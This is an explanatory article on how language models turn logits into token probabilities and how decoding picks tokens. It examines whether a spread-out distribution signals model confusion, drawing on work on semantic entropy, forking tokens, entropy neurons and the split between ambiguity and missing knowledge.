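# Token probabilities as a sign of model confusion, and greedy decoding as a way to find a model's most likely output

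## How a language model produces token probabilities and picks its words

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each *token* that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write one token at a time, repeating this computation for each one. Users normally see only the text, but many systems let developers read the probabilities and set how much randomness goes into choosing each token.

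Developers and researchers often take a low probability, or probability spread over many tokens, as a sign that the input confused the model. OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) links a low probability for the chosen answer to lower model confidence. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a Google guide to the same feature, recommends human review when the top two answers have nearly equal scores. Among research papers, *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) equates a wider spread with greater uncertainty about the next token, and *ARES* (2025) uses the spread during training as a signal of "reasoning hesitation".

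The other habit is to rerun a prompt with the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, at zero and treat the result as the model's "real" answer. The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives an example in which some training texts may put a measurement at 1,611 metres and others at 1,622, so the model assigns some probability to each. At temperature zero, the model in this example always gives the correct figure, 1,611, but a slight change to the prompt can make the wrong figure more likely, and then the answer is always wrong. Evaluations, too, typically look at one output per question, according to Song, Wang and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that removing randomness generally gave better results than leaving it in on most of the tasks tested.

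### From prompt to probabilities

Software first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the vocabulary's size as roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Tokens don't always match whole words or symbols, and in OpenAI's tutorial a single blue heart emoji takes two tokens.

The network then condenses the whole sequence into one vector, a list of between a thousand and ten thousand numbers. It also holds a vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives one score per token, the *logit*. A high logit means that the token fits the context well, but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

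pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. These n probabilities form the *next-token distribution*.

Suppose a model has only three tokens, "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday". If the prompt "The day after Sunday is" gives them logits of 2.89, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 18, 1 and 1, which sum to 20, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the prompt "The meeting is on" gives them logits of 0.47, 0.34 and 0, the exponentials are about 1.6, 1.4 and 1, which sum to 4, so the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

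Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves this and several other properties of softmax that matter below. It also points out that softmax gives every token a nonzero probability unless its logit is minus infinity, so even tokens that would turn the text into gibberish keep a small probability.

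Nothing so far involves chance. As Aboulalaâ stresses, the prompt and the trained network completely determine the logits, and the output is the whole distribution. Selecting a "best" word from it is a separate step with its own rules.

Systems that expose these probabilities usually report them as natural logarithms, called *logprobs*. A logprob of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. "Monday" has a logprob of about −0.11 after the Sunday prompt and −0.92 after the meeting prompt. In Dong's example, a model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The label "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of 98 percent, and "Positive" has a logprob of −4.82, a probability of less than 1 percent.

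### Measuring the spread

The *margin*, the gap in probability between the top token and the runner-up, is the simplest measure of how close the choice was. It is 0.85 for the Sunday prompt and 0.05, a near tie, for the meeting prompt. Dong subtracts logprobs instead, which compares the two tokens by ratio and gives gaps of 2.89 and 0.13. Both measures ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

*Entropy* takes in all of it:

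H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base two. In the Sunday distribution, "Monday" contributes 0.14 bits and the other two tokens contribute 0.22 each, for a total of about 0.57. The meeting distribution has an entropy of about 1.56 bits. The maximum for three tokens is about 1.58 bits, when each has a probability of one third, so the meeting distribution is almost flat.

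Entropy differs from the probability of the chosen token, though people who read token probabilities as a sign of confusion often conflate the two. *ARES* points out that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token sampled from it. If sampling picks "Friday" after the Sunday prompt, the chosen token has a probability of only 0.05, yet the entropy at that step is still low. "Monday" is the most likely token after the meeting prompt, but the entropy there is high even if it is picked.

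Entropy figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 times the value in bits. Some, including *ARES*, compute entropy after applying the temperature, so the result depends on the temperature setting. Outsiders also cannot compute the full sum, because they can get logprobs for only a limited number of tokens per position (at most five in OpenAI's tutorial and twenty in Dong's guide). *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) pools the remaining tokens into one "other" token and acknowledges that this probably underestimates the entropy slightly. In the toy model, if the system returned only "Monday" for the meeting prompt, the remaining probability of 0.60 would count as a single token, and the entropy would come out at 0.97 bits instead of 1.56. The error shrinks as the system returns more tokens.

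### Temperature

Temperature enters the softmax formula as a number T that divides every logit:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Higher values flatten it, and as T grows without limit, all tokens approach the same probability. Lower values sharpen it. The Stanford NLP Group's *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* explains that a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results so they sum to one. For the meeting prompt, the squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.345. Dividing by that sum gives about (0.46, 0.36, 0.18).

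That is a modest change, and the entropy falls only from 1.56 to 1.49 bits. When two tokens are nearly tied, the temperature must be very low before the second becomes rare. At T = 0.1 the distribution is about (0.79, 0.21, 0.01), so "Tuesday" still comes up one time in five. At T = 0.01 its chance is below two in a million. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where it would divide by zero, but Cotterell and colleagues prove that as T approaches zero, the probability of the top token tends to one and the rest tend to zero. If two tokens tie exactly for first place, the probability of each tends to one half.

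*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) helps explain why. Softmax at temperature T gives the distribution that maximises the average logit plus T times the entropy (in nats). Temperature is thus the weight given to spreading probability across tokens. When it falls to zero, only the average logit matters, so all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit.

Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so if "Monday" leads at T = 1, it leads at every other positive temperature. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, distinguishes what a model knows, which temperature doesn't change, from how widely the system explores the resulting distribution. The second habit is therefore partly right, because the temperature-zero token is the one the model ranks first at that step. But the sharpening also discards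 information. Both toy prompts end at (1, 0, 0), so a reader who sees only "Monday" twice cannot tell that one had a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.40.

### Picking the token

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. It is what temperature zero is meant to do, and it needs no random numbers.

*Sampling* draws the token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to cutting a line of length one into pieces, each as long as a token's probability, and throwing a dart at the line. After the meeting prompt, "Monday" has the longest piece, but the dart lands on it only 40 percent of the time. The throw uses no information about language. When the same prompt produces two different texts, the difference comes from the random draws, since the distribution is the same.

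Sampling at T = 1 from the full vocabulary is the only one of these methods that reproduces the model's own distribution exactly, and Aboulalaâ recommends it for studying that distribution. It can produce poor text, however, because the thousands of implausible tokens, each with a tiny probability, may add up to a few percent at every step. At 3 percent, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model has to continue the text from that mistake.

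Most systems therefore remove the tail of unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, the meeting prompt leaves "Monday" at 0.53 and "Tuesday" at 0.47. But k stays the same while the distributions vary. In Aboulalaâ's example, "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, so a fixed k lets in poor ones. After "The story begins with", many continuations are reasonable, and the same k may exclude good ones.

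*Top-p* sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, it keeps only "Monday" after the Sunday prompt but all three days after the meeting prompt. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, credits it with fixing both faults of top-k, because the number of tokens it keeps depends on the shape of the distribution. Developers often combine it with temperature. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1.0 by default in their developer interfaces, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95.

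### From one token to a whole text

Whichever method picks the token, the system appends it to the input and runs the network again. If the token is "Tuesday", the next distribution is the one for "The meeting is on Tuesday", and a date or room that follows will depend on that day. An early pick made by a narrow margin can therefore change the rest of an answer. Earlier picks also affect greedy decoding, which can fall into loops because a phrase that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again, and picking the most probable token then repeats it.

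The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(x₁ … xₘ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₘ | prompt, x₁ … xₘ₋₁)

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the largest product, so greedy output may not be the most probable text. Since logarithms turn products into sums, a text's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. In an example from OpenAI's tutorial, a 14-token reply gives the blue heart emoji and its name. Each token has a probability of at least 89 percent, and the whole reply has a probability of 72 percent.

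Products shrink quickly. Ten tokens at 0.90 each give 0.35; a hundred give less than three in 100,000. A low probability for a long text is therefore no evidence of anything unusual, and comparisons between texts of different lengths need an average. *Perplexity* supplies one, from the logprobs ℓ₁ to ℓₘ of the m tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ) / m)

A perplexity of ten means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A text whose tokens all had probability 0.40 has a perplexity of 2.5.

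OpenAI's tutorial compares two short answers from one model. The answer to whether artificial intelligence had grown in the last decade has a perplexity of 1.16, and the answer about the field's future has 1.23. OpenAI links the higher value to the second question being more speculative. This is plausible, but one pair of answers is weak evidence, and the gap is small, corresponding to typical token probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.81. Perplexity is also an average, so it doesn't show which tokens had low probabilities. In the first answer, which begins "Yes, artificial intelligence has grown significantly", the least probable token is "grown", at about 0.48, while the "Yes" that answers the question has a probability of nearly one.

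### Base models and assistants

The same arithmetic applies to two kinds of model whose probabilities come from different training. A *base model* is trained only to give high probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in a huge collection of documents, so its distribution estimates how such documents continue. This training objective does not measure whether a statement is true, so a token's probability is not necessarily the chance that an answer is right.

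*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good responses, then reward responses that people or automatic checks prefer. In the standard form of reward training that Aboulalaâ describes, each response's new probability is ideally its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled. The result is still a probability distribution, but it now reflects both what documents tend to contain and what earned reward, and it is usually more concentrated.

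*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compares one base model with two post-trained models on 240 arithmetic problems. Grover told each model to output only the final number. The base model, OLMoE-7B, almost always added other text, while one of the post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B, complied every time. As temperature rose from greedy decoding to 1.0, the base model's accuracy fell from 5.8 to 3.8 percent, while the post-trained models stayed at about 12 and 30 percent. Grover attributes this stability to post-training. That is consistent with post-trained models having more concentrated distributions, which make sampling less random, but the experiment included only one base model, which also used the fewest parameters per token.

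Many of the newest assistants no longer let users read token probabilities or control how the model picks tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, but smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, have a mode without reasoning. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anyone who wants to inspect the full distribution, or to be sure how the system picks from it, needs a model whose weights are public.

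## What a spread-out distribution can mean

A developer sees that a model gave its top token a probability of only 0.40 and concludes that the prompt confused it. The developer is assuming that a confused model, one that has no settled reading of its input or lacks the knowledge to answer, spreads its probability over many tokens. The developer is also assuming, though people seldom state it, that little besides confusion spreads a distribution out.

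Suppose a model is confused at 5 of every 100 tokens it writes, and its distribution is spread out at 4 of those 5. Suppose the distribution is also spread out at 16 of the other 95 tokens, for harmless reasons. Then the model is confused at only 4 of the 20 tokens with spread-out distributions, so inferring confusion from spread would be wrong four times out of five.

Training alone guarantees some harmless spread. Suppose the words "The meeting is on" occur 100 times in the training text, followed by "Monday" 40 times, "Tuesday" 35 times and "Friday" 25 times. The average training loss for these cases is −(0.40 ln p₁ + 0.35 ln p₂ + 0.25 ln p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's probabilities for the three days. The loss is lowest when these probabilities equal the shares in the text. Perfect training would therefore produce the near-flat meeting distribution of the previous section, and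 a model that put 0.99 on "Monday" would fit the text poorly.

Real models come close to this ideal on many inputs. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models' distributions with the actual shares of next tokens in their training data. The two agreed almost perfectly for a significant fraction of inputs, and agreement generally rose with model size and training compute. They differed greatly on a long tail of inputs. Some of these differences may come from the model and some from noise, since a context that occurs only a few times gives a poor estimate of the shares.

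### Five causes of spread

| Cause | Example | How sampled outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Many wordings of one answer | "What is the capital of France?" | "Paris" or "It's Paris": in wording only |
| Many acceptable continuations | "Write a short biography of this chemist" | Family first or career first: in content, but all are acceptable |
| A choice of direction in reasoning | "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" | Factoring or the quadratic formula: in route, but both give 2 and 3 |
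| An ambiguous question | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Tbilisi or Atlanta: in meaning, and each is right on one reading |
| Missing knowledge | "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" | In meaning, and most are wrong |

The protein question comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The correct answer is that stard10 transports lipids. Meta's assistant Llama 2 Chat 70B generated one answer in which the protein regulates the mTOR pathway, another in which it regulates the cell's skeleton, and a third in which it inhibits an enzyme used in recombination.

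A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is clearly confused. The Georgia question is a borderline case. A model that knows both capitals may still be unsure which Georgia is meant, but that is because the question is ambiguous. A single distribution cannot show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question is ambiguous. The other three causes involve no confusion. The list is also incomplete, since a request to roll a die should produce a spread-out distribution too.

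### One answer in several wordings

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so every synonym takes its share from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the effect after the "surface forms", or wordings, that compete. One of their examples is the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers:

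| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.40 |
| USA | 0.30 |
| United States of America | 0.19 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.01 |
| Canada | 0.10 |

The four names for the United States have a total probability of 0.90, and the entropy over the two countries is only 0.47 bits. The model looks less sure than this if each name counts as a separate answer, because the most likely one has a probability of only 0.40 and the entropy over the five answers is 1.90 bits.

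When the model writes freely, competition between wordings does little harm, because almost any draw gives a correct answer. It matters when someone reads the probability of one wording as the model's confidence, or when a multiple-choice test scores each listed option by its probability. If the options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", the wrong answer, Canada, scores higher, at 0.10 to 0.01. Holtzman and colleagues describe GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, making this mistake when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

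They also measured how much the probabilities of two wordings can differ. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a logprob of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second explanation is as good as the first but was about 55 times less probable. When the researchers reversed the sentence and measured the probability of the bar closing given each explanation, both logprobs were about −12. The model now had to predict the same words in both cases, so the earlier difference had come from the wording of the answer.

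Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as the word "because" alone. A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity cancels out. On the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But on the easier questions of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 percent.

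A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), examined when competition can change a multiple-choice result. It measures competition as the total probability of all wordings of each option minus the probability of the listed wording, summed over the options. In the example with "U.S. of A." and "Canada" this is 0.89. Competition cannot change the choice if all the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the options had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, for example, the remaining 0.05 could not close the gap of 0.45. Synonyms therefore always make the model seem less certain of a single wording, but they only sometimes change which option wins.

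### Entropy over meanings

If wording is the problem, the natural remedy is to compute entropy over meanings. Farquhar and colleagues call this *semantic entropy* and estimate it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A second language model, or a smaller one built to judge entailment, makes this decision.
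3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute the entropy over groups.

The test must run in both directions because "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but not the reverse. For models whose probabilities are hidden, a simpler version uses each group's share of the samples instead of its probability.

Suppose a model starts its answer to "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 40 percent of the time, "It's" 30 percent and "France's" 30 percent, and always goes on to name Paris. The entropy of the first token is 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. But all the sampled answers have the same meaning, so they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. Now suppose another model gives the same three probabilities to "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille". The entropy of the first token is again 1.57 bits, but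 the answers form three groups, so the semantic entropy is also 1.57 bits. Someone looking only at the sizes of the first-token probabilities could not tell the two models apart.

The entropy over complete answers equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. In the North America example, the 1.90 bits are 0.47 for the country plus 1.43 for how to name it. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured the wording part separately and found that it correlated only weakly with whether an answer was right. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy picked out wrong answers better than entropy over wordings did. Both findings support leaving out the wording part.

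Long answers need an extra step before they can be grouped by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, and found that when it rewrote a sentence, the new one might describe the person's profession instead of their family. The model was uncertain about the order of the facts, but it may still have known them. They therefore split each biography into single claims, generated questions answered by each claim, sampled three new answers to each question, and then grouped the answers by meaning.

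Grouping requires judgement and can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment test put these into separate groups because the year does not entail the day, which caused a false alarm. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes every time. In a mathematics example from Liang and colleagues, the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so the entropy over meanings is low.

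Liang and colleagues describe several later methods that replace the all-or-nothing grouping with a score for how similar each pair of answers is. These methods treat the answers as points in a network, linked by those scores, and compute the spread from the whole network. Under such a score, "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as nearly the same answer. Another problem is that a small sample can miss some answers, which makes the estimate too low. If an answer has a probability of 0.05, ten samples will miss it 60 percent of the time. According to Liang and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues (2026) showed that common estimates are too low for this reason and proposed a correction that estimates the full number of meanings.

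Even perfect grouping removes only the spread that comes from wording. Ask for a name for a cat, and the answers will differ in meaning although all of them are fine. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, address this case by comparing the probabilities of many complete texts. They argue that a confident model may give high probability to several good texts, as long as it gives little to the rest. Using *beam search*, which extends many promising texts in parallel, they collected 100 candidates for each input and computed two scores:

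- *Ratio* divides the probability of the top text by that of the k-th. They tuned k for each task.
- *Tail thinness* rescales the 100 probabilities to sum to one, squares each and adds up the squares.

If all 100 texts are equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the tail thinness is 0.01. If three good texts equally share almost all the probability, the ratio is very large for any k above three, and the tail thinness is 0.33. In this second case, the top text has a probability of about a third, which on its own would make the model look unsure.

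Flores and colleagues tested the scores on translation, question answering and summarisation with two small models, BART and Flan-T5, which they trained further for each task. The new scores matched output quality better than earlier measures did on six of nine datasets for BART and four of nine for Flan-T5. The scores did poorly on news summaries, perhaps because a news story has more than 100 good summaries. Neither score accounts for meaning, so two equally probable texts that contradict each other would count as a sign of confidence.

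Token entropy can also be low when sampled answers disagree in meaning. Averaging is one cause. If one token in a 20-token answer has an entropy of 2 bits and the others have none, the mean is only 0.1 bits, although that token may be the name or date that matters. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a more extreme case in models with fewer than three billion parameters. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, yet repeated samples often disagreed. On one multiple-choice question, the token entropy was zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

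These two figures cannot describe the same distribution. If every token had a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports, five draws would almost never produce four different letters. Each combination also covered only 20 to 50 questions, so the result is weak evidence that token entropy fails in small models.

### Decision points in written-out reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most tokens in that reasoning are nearly certain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, at temperature 1. They collected more than a million tokens and computed the entropy at each. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64 percent of tokens and above 0.672 for only 20 percent. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, an entropy of 0.672 corresponds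 to a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however", "suppose", "assume", "since" and "thus". The researchers call these *forking tokens* because they open a new step, correct an earlier one or introduce an assumption.

To test the interpretation, they changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the threshold. Lowering it only at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at the forks gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that high entropy at the forks is confusion, because making a confused model pick its most likely token more often should not have hurt accuracy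 so much.

A training experiment gives similar evidence. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for correct final answers, but used only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy to update them.

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 |

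AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gain, 11 points, is about three problems, though each score averages 16 attempts. Training on the other 80 percent of tokens made results much worse. The forks seem to come mostly from the original text training. After reward training, about 87 percent of the 14B model's highest-entropy positions were the same as in the base model.

At a decision point, a model can be unsure which route to take without being unsure of the answer. A model that solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 may be evenly split between "Factor" and "Use", which gives one bit of entropy at that token. If both routes reliably lead to 2 and 3, the entropy of the final answer is zero. Some forks reflect doubt, since "wait" often precedes a check of an earlier step, but the entropy at a fork does not show whether the model is in doubt or just choosing a route.

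High entropy at a single token also doesn't reliably mark a fork in the reasoning. *ARES*, which studied models that reason about images as well as text, found that punctuation and function words often have high entropy, while "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where the argument changes direction. Averaging over four to eight consecutive tokens located these turning points better, but averaging over 16 or more blurred them. Correct solutions contained fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. A rule that treats high entropy as a warning would therefore tend to flag correct solutions more than incorrect ones on the hard problems.

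### How the network sets the spread

Part of the spread comes from a mechanism that acts almost like a built-in temperature setting. Each layer of the network adds to the vector used to predict the next token. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales this vector to a standard size, and the network compares it with each token's vector to get the logits. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied *entropy neurons*, units in the last layer that make large additions to the vector in directions that barely affect any logit.

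Such an addition affects the logits indirectly, by making the vector longer. If the part that determines the logits has length 1, and a neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 1.73, the total length is 2. Normalisation then halves the whole vector, so every logit is half as large, which is the same as doubling the temperature. In the Sunday example, halving the logits lowers the probability of "Monday" from 0.90 to 0.68 and raises the entropy from 0.57 to 1.23 bits, while the ranking stays the same.

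Stolfo and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by fixing neurons at their average activity, once with normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect that fixing six entropy neurons had on the model's predictions, but it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, in models of up to seven billion parameters.

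The same study describes *token frequency neurons*, which move the distribution towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. That frequency is a sensible fallback when a model has little information about the next token. Entropy neurons also become active when a passage starts to repeat itself. They spread the distribution out even though the model has an obvious candidate for the next token, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

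*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides further evidence. It retrained GPT-2 models to work without the normalisation step, and the resulting models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the three most important entropy neurons no longer had any effect. But retraining alone also weakened these neurons, so removing normalisation may not account for all of the change.

Entropy neurons may do more than adjust the distribution's spread. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. The model was more likely to switch from one source to the other when entropy neurons were turned off than when random sets of neurons were. In such conflicts, entropy neurons therefore don't act like a temperature setting, because temperature never changes which token ranks first.

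Entropy neurons probably do not explain why post-trained models have more concentrated distributions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with nearly identical properties. The cause could still be how strongly these neurons respond, or other parts of the network.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) computes a provisional distribution at every layer to find when the distribution narrows. Through roughly the first 85 percent of layers, entropy stayed above 2 nats (2.9 bits) and the top two logits were nearly tied. Within three of the remaining layers, the gap between them grew to more than 4, which makes the top token at least 55 times as probable as the runner-up, and entropy fell to almost zero. In base models, this sharp narrowing was rare on wrong answers (97 cases, or 0.4 percent). After post-training,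 it accompanied 1,366 confident factual errors in Mistral-7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B. A concentrated final distribution can therefore follow many layers with no clear favourite. Part of the high early entropy may be an artefact, though, because the middle layers may not hold information in the form that the final step requires.

The middle layers have some influence on the final spread. As a network reads a sentence, the vectors for successive tokens trace a path. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured how sharply this path bends in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Sharper bending correlated with higher entropy at the next token, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation. When the researchers nudged the vectors along the path's own directions,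 entropy changed with the curvature. Nudges in unrelated directions had no such effect, which suggests that the link is causal, though small.

The best evidence that spread reflects uncertainty comes from tasks where spread has few other possible causes. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov, 2026) tested four models that handle both images and text on three perceptual tasks and one memory task, each requiring a simple choice. The answer logits tracked an internal quantity that represents the evidence for each option. When the models could decline to answer, they withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, and accuracy on the rest rose nearly to its ceiling. When the set of answers is fixed, probability can't be split between synonyms or different routes to an answer, so a near tie is much better evidence of uncertainty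 than it is in free text.

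## Ambiguous input and missing knowledge

Even when the set of answers is fixed, two answers can be nearly tied for different reasons, which call for different responses. If a model is split between Tbilisi and Atlanta because the user wrote only "Georgia", it should ask which Georgia the user means. If it is split between two guesses about a protein, it should look the protein up or decline to answer.

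Technical papers call ambiguity *aleatoric uncertainty* and missing knowledge *epistemic uncertainty*. Better training can remove only epistemic uncertainty, because an ambiguous input has several correct answers, and even a model with complete knowledge would have to divide its probability among them.

A user can resolve some ambiguity by adding a detail, such as "the country", but ambiguity remains when a clear question has several correct answers. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to "What is one component of the fire triangle?"

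### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both kinds of uncertainty by comparing two distributions over answers, counting different wordings of an answer as one. The model's distribution is p. The true distribution, p*, gives each correct answer its proper share. The two are related by

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

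- CE(p*, p) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p(answer) when the answers come from the true distribution. It is the same quantity as the average training loss in the meeting example, and it stands for total uncertainty.
- H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures ambiguity. It does not depend on the model.
- KL(p* ‖ p) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true distribution to the model's, which measures missing knowledge. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives too little probability to answers that deserve more.

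One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. The true distribution in their data is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. If a model gives Elsa 0.90 and Anna 0.10, the cross-entropy is about 1.2 bits, of which 0.9 come from the question's ambiguity and 0.3 from the model's missing knowledge.

The equation does not include the model's own entropy, H(p), which is about 0.5 bits here. Entropy is the only one of these quantities that a developer can compute from token probabilities, because the others require the true distribution, which is usually unknown. Treating entropy as a sign of missing knowledge therefore requires a further argument connecting H(p) to KL(p* ‖ p).

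### When only one answer is correct

Such an argument exists for questions with a single correct answer. The true distribution puts all its probability on that answer, so the ambiguity term is zero and the missing-knowledge term is −log p(correct answer). Tomov and colleagues prove two results about this quantity.

High entropy guarantees missing knowledge. Suppose a model is choosing among three answers and its entropy is at least 1.5 bits. No answer can then have a probability above 0.50, because the distribution (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and any higher top probability would bring the entropy below that. The model therefore gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.50, so at least 1 bit of knowledge is missing.

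Low entropy is a weaker assurance. If the entropy is at most 0.47 bits, one answer must have a probability of at least 0.90. If that answer is correct, missing knowledge is at most 0.15 bits. If it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.10, and missing knowledge is at least 3.3 bits. The entropy can be the same in both cases, but a model with a low average loss cannot make many errors with a loss of at least 3.3 bits. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 bits and 80 percent of the model's answers have entropy this low. Then at most 0.5 / (3.3 × 0.8), or 19 percent, of those answers can be wrong.

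When a question has a single answer, it is reasonable to read spread in a model's output probabilities as confusion, provided the spread is over meanings rather than wordings. Trusting low entropy also requires that the model be good on average.

### When several answers are correct

Without the assumption of a single correct answer, the connection breaks. Suppose a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each in response to both of these questions:

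- "What is one component of the fire triangle?" All three answers are correct. If the true distribution is also an even split, it matches the model's exactly, and missing knowledge is zero.
- "Which component of the fire triangle does a fire blanket cut off?" Only oxygen is correct. Missing knowledge is −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits.

Any score computed from the model's distribution must be the same for both questions, because the three probabilities are the same. The entropy is 1.58 bits and the margin is zero in both cases.

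The same argument works for any distribution over K answers. Missing knowledge is zero if the true distribution equals the model's, but it is at least log K if the only correct answer is the one the model gives the lowest probability, because the smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K. So even when the model's distribution looks confident, its missing knowledge can be zero or large.

Tomov and colleagues point out that the obstacle is the unknown amount of ambiguity, rather than ambiguity itself. If a developer knew that the true distribution was close to even, entropy would be informative again, but low entropy, rather than high, would be the warning sign.

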